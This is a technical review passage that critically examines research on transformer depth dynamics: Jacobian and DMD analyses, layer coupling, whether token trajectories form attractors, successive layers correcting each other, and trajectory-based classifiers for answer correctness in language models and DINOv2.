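In DINOv2, DMD gave eigenvalues near the positive real axis, which suggests little rotation. In language models, the Jacobians had complex eigenvalues almost everywhere. These results are partly compatible, since an eigenvalue such as 0.98 + 0.02i is both complex and near the positive real axis.

The rest can arise because DMD describes the path the state actually takes, while the Jacobian describes how the state would respond to a disturbance. For example, suppose a state has three coordinates. At each layer, the first moves halfway to 4, and the other two rotate together by 90 degrees around zero. If those two start at zero, they stay there, so DMD finds no rotation. The Jacobian still has the complex eigenvalues ±i, because any disturbance of those two coordinates would keep rotating forever.

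Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the difference to averaging, which can cancel rotations. But the two studies also differ in the kind of model, the number of directions (ten versus several thousand) and whether one matrix covers all layers. Computing both descriptions on DINOv2 would show which of these differences matters. The Jacobian is more relevant to attraction because a basin is defined by what happens to disturbed states.

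### Whether successive layers act along the same directions

Jacobians can also test whether layers repeat a computation, since layers that do should respond to the same input directions and write to the same output directions. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested this in more than 30 language models. It left out the skip connection, because its identity matrix would make any two layers look alike.

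Let V′ and U′ contain the main input and output directions of one layer, and let R be the Jacobian of another layer's update. Aubry and colleagues computed

U′ᵀ R V′

If the two layers share their main directions, this matrix is nearly diagonal and contains R's largest singular values. This pattern, called coupling, appeared in trained models but not in untrained ones. It grew during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers. Coupling is better evidence of shared computation than similar token vectors are, because the skip connection cannot produce it.

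Models with stronger coupling had higher benchmark scores (R² = 0.8). In three small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the R² between coupling and accuracy was 0.93, but those data points came from successive stages of training, and anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy.

Aubry and colleagues use coupling to explain why vectors in most of their models grow exponentially with depth. If every layer had the same R and its input and output directions coincided, a vector's component along direction i would grow by a factor of 1 + s_i per layer, where s_i is the singular value. The vectors' directions would then settle without any distance between vectors shrinking. For example, if growth per layer is 10 per cent along one direction and 2 per cent along another, a vector that starts halfway between them ends within 3 degrees of the faster-growing direction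 after 40 layers.

Layer normalisation removes a vector's length, so R has almost no effect on the vector itself. This derivation's assumption that the update equals R times the vector is therefore false. The input and output directions also differ, at least in the three models that Fernando and Guitchounts studied. In Llama, they found that one layer's main output directions overlapped with the next layer's main input directions no more than expected by chance.

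The two sets of results are compatible if the layers share one set of directions for reading and another for writing. Suppose every layer responds to a disturbance along v by adding s times as much along a perpendicular direction u. Such layers are perfectly coupled, and n of them together give

(I + s u vᵀ)ⁿ = I + n s u vᵀ

With s = 0.5, a disturbance of length 1 along v produces one of length 16 along u after 32 layers. The growth is linear rather than exponential, and the product is strongly non-normal. Layers can therefore repeat nearly the same computation without having an attractor.

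### A small linear model for each layer

One matrix per layer can predict well how some changes to a token's representation affect the output. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, added a vector representing a concept, such as toxicity, to the last token before each layer of GPT-2 and measured how much the concept's score changed at the output. They predicted this change from each layer's Jacobian, reduced to 32 directions. Across layers, the predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.77 in the smallest model, 0.81 in the medium one and 0.995 in GPT-2 Large.

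The result shows that a few directions are enough to track one kind of disturbance. One of the 32 directions was the concept vector itself, and Nettasinghe and Joseph chose the others to follow where disturbances along it lead. The result doesn't show that GPT-2 Large is a nearly linear network, because the disturbances were small, and a network's response to small changes is nearly linear by definition. Three models from one family are also little evidence for a general trend with size.

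Nettasinghe and Joseph held all the other tokens fixed. This makes no difference for the last token of a language model, since earlier tokens cannot attend to it. In DINOv2 every token attends to every other, so disturbing the class token changes the patch tokens, which change the class token again in later layers. A Jacobian for one token alone would omit this feedback.

### Measuring contraction in DINOv2

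The full Jacobian of a DINOv2 Giant layer would have about 400,000 rows and 400,000 columns. Standard software can multiply it by a chosen disturbance without constructing the matrix, using roughly as much compute as running the layer. Repeating these multiplications gives the largest singular values.

Since Jacobs and colleagues study directions, the relevant matrix for a single token is the one that acts on disturbances of its direction:

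D_ℓ = (|x(ℓ)| / |x(ℓ+1)|) · Π_(ℓ+1) J_ℓ Π_ℓ

Here Π_ℓ removes the part of a disturbance that lies along the token's vector at layer ℓ, since that part would change only the vector's length. The fraction in front is the effect of dilution, and the rest is the layer's own response. If the largest singular value of the product of the D_ℓ were below 1 only because of the fractions, the directions would converge through dilution alone. If it stayed below 1 with the fractions removed, the late layers of DINOv2 would be shrinking small disturbances along every direction, as an attractor requires.

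## Trajectories in language models and what they reveal about answers

The last layers of a language model have to turn each token's vector into a prediction of the next token. The vector for "Paris", for example, must end as a prediction of the word after "Paris" rather than a better description of the city. DINOv2 isn't trained to predict the next token, so its token vectors could easily move differently through the last layers.

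The word "trajectory" also has two meanings in this research. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path of one token through the layers vertical, and the path of the newest token at a single layer, as the model generates text, horizontal. Farid (2026) makes the same distinction in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. A result about one kind of path does not carry over to the other. The vertical path has only 6 to about 100 steps, each with its own weights, while generation runs the same network for every new token. A model stuck repeating a phrase is therefore a better candidate for an attractor than a token's path through the layers, although the model's full context keeps growing.

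### Similar directions and longer steps

A year before their Jacobian study, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its vector before each attention and feed-forward step, which gives 64 states for 32 layers. With depth, successive states pointed in more similar directions, but the distance between them grew, most steeply in the last third of the network.

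Both can happen because the vectors grow. A perpendicular update of length 3 turns a vector of length 10 by 17 degrees, so the cosine between old and new is 0.96. A perpendicular update of length 15 turns a vector of length 100 by only 8.5 degrees, for a cosine of 0.99. Dilution would therefore produce rising similarity, so rising similarity does not show that the token is coming to rest.

The recordings also stop just before the last feed-forward step, so the curves leave out its update. This omission matters because a last layer can sharply change the direction of token representations, as Liu and colleagues found in Pythia.

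Smaller models also show a late drop in similarity between neighbouring layers. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-2, the cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network and 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, then fell to 0.60 to 0.70. With random weights, it stayed above 0.92 throughout. So high similarity between layers does not require training, and vectors turn more between layers in the trained models than in the untrained ones.

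### Moving a state to a new place

To test for attraction in Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state instead of adding noise to it. They computed the two principal components v₁ and v₂ of the recorded states and laid a grid of about 10 by 10 points over that plane. For each grid point (z₁, z₂), they replaced the state at a chosen layer with

x̃ = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

where μ is the average state over all passages and depths. They then plotted where the next 12 half-layers took it, using a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

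States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closest to the undisturbed path. Those moved at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those moved at layer 31 ended even farther away. The paper's abstract and a section heading place the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but recovery was best for states moved in the middle of the network. Jacobs and colleagues, by contrast, argue that attraction in DINOv2 is strongest in the last phase.

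The first and last layers were poor places to test whether a displaced state recovers. Llama's layers run from 0 to 31, so a state displaced at layer 31 is recorded only once afterwards and has too little time to return. At layer 0 the vectors are still short, so if the grid covered the same range at every layer, the displacement there was far larger relative to the vector than at later layers.

The replacement also sets the other 4,094 components to their average values, so the new state loses nearly everything specific to the prompt, and the grid points differ only in the two plotted components. Later layers could produce similar updates for all of them simply because they are so alike. A return in the plot also would not show whether the error outside the plane had shrunk. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the method may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest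 adding noise or swapping in states from other texts.

Other measurements make general contraction in language models less likely. Farid found that training makes each layer of Pythia stretch small disturbances more, although the directions that successive layers stretch become less aligned. The later Jacobian study of Llama also found strong amplification along a few directions. A disturbed token could still recover along the other directions, so the grid result might hold only for the two components tested.

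### Basins or clusters

Pandey and colleagues looked for basins by comparing prompts with related meanings. Thirty of their 150 prompts were about animals, vehicles or emotions, ten of each. They averaged each prompt's token vectors, scaled the result to length 1 and computed a convergence index at every layer:

index = average distance to other categories − average distance within the category

The index began near zero and rose from the middle of the network onwards. It peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. With randomly assigned categories the peak was only 0.02 to 0.03, so the clusters reflect meaning.

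They are weaker evidence for what the paper calls attractor-like basins. The index can rise even if related prompts don't move closer together. For example, if the distance within categories stays at 0.6 while the distance between them grows from 0.62 to 1.1, the index climbs from 0.02 to 0.5. Plotting the distance within categories alone would show whether related prompts converge. Even if they do, the layers might be moving each category by a fixed amount, as in the earlier toy example, where the late layers' steps depend only on the class.

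The shuffled-layer control does not help with this. Pandey and colleagues put the stored states in random order and recomputed the measures, and the steady rise disappeared, but shuffling would remove the trend from any rising curve, whatever caused it. A real test would shuffle the layers themselves rather than their stored states.

Two details call for caution about the numbers. The caption of a figure on ambiguous words mentions "mock data" and gives a 6.5-fold separation, while the text gives 5.6-fold for GPT-2. The reported angles between successive updates, 0.27 to 0.83 radians, correspond to cosines of 0.96 to 0.67, which would make the paths remarkably straight. Averaging over tokens may explain part of this, since it removes movements that differ from token to token. Pandey and colleagues describe all their findings as observational and leave causal tests to later work.

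*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) similarly conjectures that the layers of Llama 3.1 act like a dynamical system with attractors. Prompts about *The Lord of the Rings*, Python or romantic literature appeared to collapse into separate regions, each at a different layer. The paper uses these regions to change the model's output, for example to translate between programming languages. Such interventions can work without attraction, because moving a state into the Python region may change what the model writes even if no nearby state would have drifted there on its own.

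In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) describe "attractor basins" along the horizontal kind of path. They used a standard algorithm to cluster final-layer states collected over the course of generated texts. The average silhouette score was 0.517, where 1 means perfectly separated clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. They report that real sequences scored higher than a baseline with the states in random order. But a silhouette score doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the same states shouldn't change it, and the baseline must have differed in some other way. Even well-separated clusters are basins only if disturbed states return to them.

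### Do successive steps reverse each other?

Anderson (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Thought* that trajectories do not flow smoothly to attractors. He had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reason through problems in law, science, code and mathematics, and measured the cosine between successive steps. He calls this coherence, but it differs from the coherence of patch tokens, which compares many tokens' updates at one layer. The cosine was between −0.40 and −0.42 in all eight combinations of model and subject. Anderson interprets this as a universal zig-zag, possibly caused by attention and feed-forward steps pulling in opposite directions.

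However, his steps run from one generated token to the next, always at the final layer. They contain no information about what attention and feed-forward operations do inside the network, so the result does not contradict any study of depth. The result is also close to what unrelated states would give. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be independent random vectors with the same mean and the same average squared distance s² from it. The two steps are h₁ − h₀ and h₂ − h₁. They share h₁ with opposite signs, so their dot product averages −s², while each has an average squared length of 2s². In many dimensions their cosine is therefore about −0.5.

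Mild similarity between neighbouring tokens brings this to the observed value. If states one token apart have correlation r and states two apart have r², the expected cosine is −(1 − r)/2. A correlation of 0.2 gives −0.4. Anderson takes zero as the value for random movement, which is right for a random walk, where each step starts from the previous position. Successive tokens are different words, and the model makes a different prediction at each, so their states need not form such a walk. This account would also explain why the cosine changed little with subject or model size.

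In many language models, each layer partly reverses the update made by the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of successive layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the cosine between these updates averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this reversal. If two successive updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed the same way.

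These values are unlikely to arise by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below −0.1 between independent random vectors is more than six standard deviations from the mean. If the two updates are instead drawn independently from each layer's actual outputs, to allow for directions that a layer favours, the deviation is still about three standard deviations. The reversal comes from training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of training, appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent and then spread.

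Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's update, and the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Using Jacobians, they found that the next layer cancelled the change one for one in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set. This is good evidence for active correction in the sense used for noise tests, because dilution does not change an error's length. The correction also occurs in ordinary runs, where there is no damage to repair. But it occurs only in some directions, and cancelling a layer's output over one step does not show that whole states converge.

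Reversals in direction aren't evidence against an attractor either. Suppose each step moves a point one and a half times its distance to a target at 4. Starting from 0, the point goes to 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75. Each step reverses the previous one, so the cosine between them is −1, yet the distance to the target halves each time. System A in the earlier toy example, which moves halfway to its target at each step, converges equally fast with a cosine of +1, so we can't tell from the angle between steps whether a system attracts nearby states.

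Patrawala and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. These corrections were more frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline character averaged 12.4 corrected layer pairs, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". They also cite work on vision transformers that found positive cosines between layers' updates. If DINOv2 follows that pattern, its layers build on one another's changes, whereas layers in many language models partly undo the previous change.

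A third kind of oscillation concerns single coordinates of the residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the 64 states and counted the full turns in the path's direction. The average was 10.74, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers, and they liken the paths to unstable periodic orbits. The count is not evidence of such orbits, because a random walk of 64 values with independent, normally distributed steps also makes about 11 turns on average if one calculates the rate of change from the values on either side. A value that rises and falls tends to circle in such a plot, because it moves right when its rate of change is positive and left when it is negative. Shuffling removes the turns by breaking the link between a value's rate of change and its next position.

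### Judging answers by how the vectors move

A path can contain useful information even if it has no attractor. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) used paths to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave a model a question followed by one candidate answer, and recorded the update each layer made to each token's representation.

They first tried simple summaries, such as step length, how quickly step length changed, how much the path bent and how long it was in total. Step length worked best, but no summary was reliable across datasets and models. They then put all the updates in one long sequence, layer by layer and token by token, and trained a small recurrent network on it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory.

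The main baseline for the motion classifier was a linear probe on the middle layer's vector for the answer's last token. Both were trained on one dataset and tested on the others. The nine datasets covered school science, yes-or-no questions, everyday knowledge, social situations and story endings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the motion classifier had a higher average score than the probe on the other datasets for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. The probe was sometimes better on the dataset used for training.

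Further variants help to identify where the gain comes from. The table gives average accuracy on the eight datasets not used for training:

| What the classifier receives | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the middle layer, last token (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| Updates at the middle layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
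| Updates at all layers, last token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Updates at all layers, all tokens | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| The same updates without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| States at all layers, all tokens | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

In the second row, a recurrent network that receives updates from only one layer does no better than the probe. Following the last token through all layers adds 3 to 5 points, which is the most direct evidence that depth helps. The last row complicates the argument for motion, because the states themselves did better than the updates for two of the three training sets, though much worse for the third. Much of the advantage over the probe therefore comes from using many layers and tokens, whether the input is states or updates.

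Order also seems to matter, since removing it lowers performance by 4 to 6 points. But the version without order lacks information about which layer each update came from. Adding the layer number to each update would show how much of the drop comes from losing that information and how much from losing the sequence.

Choosing a better layer for the probe narrows its gap with the motion classifier only a little. For ARC-Easy, using the best of the last 16 layers raised the probe's average over all nine datasets from 72.4 to 73.8 per cent, compared with 77.8 for the motion classifier. For OpenBookQA, it raised the average from 67.1 to 69.2, compared with 78.4.

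Damirchi and colleagues also compared their motion classifier with the language model's own answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, Llama averaged 75.7 per cent over the nine datasets. The classifier exceeded that average after training on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy or OpenBookQA, but not after training on any of the other five. After training on ARC-Easy, it also beat low-rank adaptation, which trains a small change to the model's weights, on four of the five other datasets tested.

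After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the classifier scored 96.9 per cent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. It scored only 85.1 per cent after training on BoolQ itself, and Llama with worked examples scored 83.8 per cent. This is hard to explain if the classifier detects a general sign of truth. It might instead be using a surface feature that happens to separate the candidate answers.

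The method also detected toxic text. After training on one set of prompts, it transferred better than the probe to ToxiGen, a benchmark with few obvious keywords, in all four models tested. In Llama, it scored 84.2 per cent and the probe scored 79.6. A version that used states instead of updates scored 82.0 in Llama, but did slightly better than the update version in one of the other models.

### Is motion enough?

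*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that an update is hard to interpret without knowing where it starts, because the same change could be right in one context and wrong in another. The paper keeps the motion classifier and adds two descriptions of location. One gives the token's direction at six layers between the first quarter and the last eighth of the network. The other compresses the states at those layers into one of 128 regions.

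Strictly speaking, a complete list of updates leaves out very little about location, because adding them up recovers every later state except for the starting vector:

x(ℓ) = x(0) + d(0) + d(1) + … + d(ℓ−1)

Here d(k) is the update that turns x(k) into x(k+1). The starting vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. So if location helps, it is mainly because a small classifier trained on limited data does not learn to compute this sum.

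The study scores an item as correct only if the right answer beats every wrong one. On ARC-Challenge, with training on the same dataset, motion alone scored 62.2 per cent, less than the single-layer probe's 69.0. The combination scored 74.2. These figures are not comparable with those of Damirchi and colleagues, who report 82.2 per cent for motion on the same dataset and model. Across three language models, with averages over three training sets and eight reasoning benchmarks, the results were:

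| Language model | Single-layer probe | Motion | Motion and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

Motion alone wins on one model, ties on another and loses on the third, so the advantage reported in March is not general. The combination wins on all three by at least 8 points.

A larger classifier alone does not explain that gain, since making the motion network four times as wide still left it about 10 points behind on the reasoning sets. The location inputs also do more than pass on the answer's wording. A regression recovered 8.6 per cent of the variation in wording from the middle-layer state that the probe uses, but less than 1 per cent from the motion classifier's summary or from either description of location.

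Another experiment trained a version with a separate score for each input, using ARC-Challenge and Llama:

| Test set | Motion | Direction at six layers | Region | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze | 81.6 | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert | 40.3 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC | 60.3 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 65.0 |

On the first two sets, which test reasoning, the directions alone come within 2 points of the full combination. On FACTOR-expert, where each wrong option changes one fact in a correct text, the directions alone beat the full combination by 12 points. Motion is the best single input only on VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from where the token is at several layers rather than how it moves between them.

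The results for different layers also suggest that the shape of the whole path is not what matters. Taking location from six layers in the middle third of the network gave an average of 75.6 per cent on the reasoning sets, compared with 63.7 for the first third and 69.5 for the last. Using all 32 layers gave 74.0, slightly less than the six middle layers alone.

Several layers are therefore more informative than one, but the evidence that the path itself matters is weaker. A linear probe is also a fairly weak baseline for networks with millions of parameters. A fairer baseline would be a nonlinear classifier given the states of a single middle layer for all the answer's tokens. Training on the location inputs alone, without motion, would show how much the updates add.

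Some benchmarks allow high scores without any use of a model's internal states. Picking the shortest answer scores 88.8 per cent on TriviaQA and 95.9 on HaluEval, two common tests of factual errors, so the August paper excludes both. It also compares the classifiers with a baseline that requires no training, the probability Llama gives each answer. This baseline averaged 55.1 per cent on the reasoning sets, 18 points below the combination, but beat the combination by 5 to 14 points on the three FACTOR sets. All these tests supply the candidate answers, so they do not establish whether a classifier could judge a single answer on its own or find a mistake in reasoning the model wrote itself.
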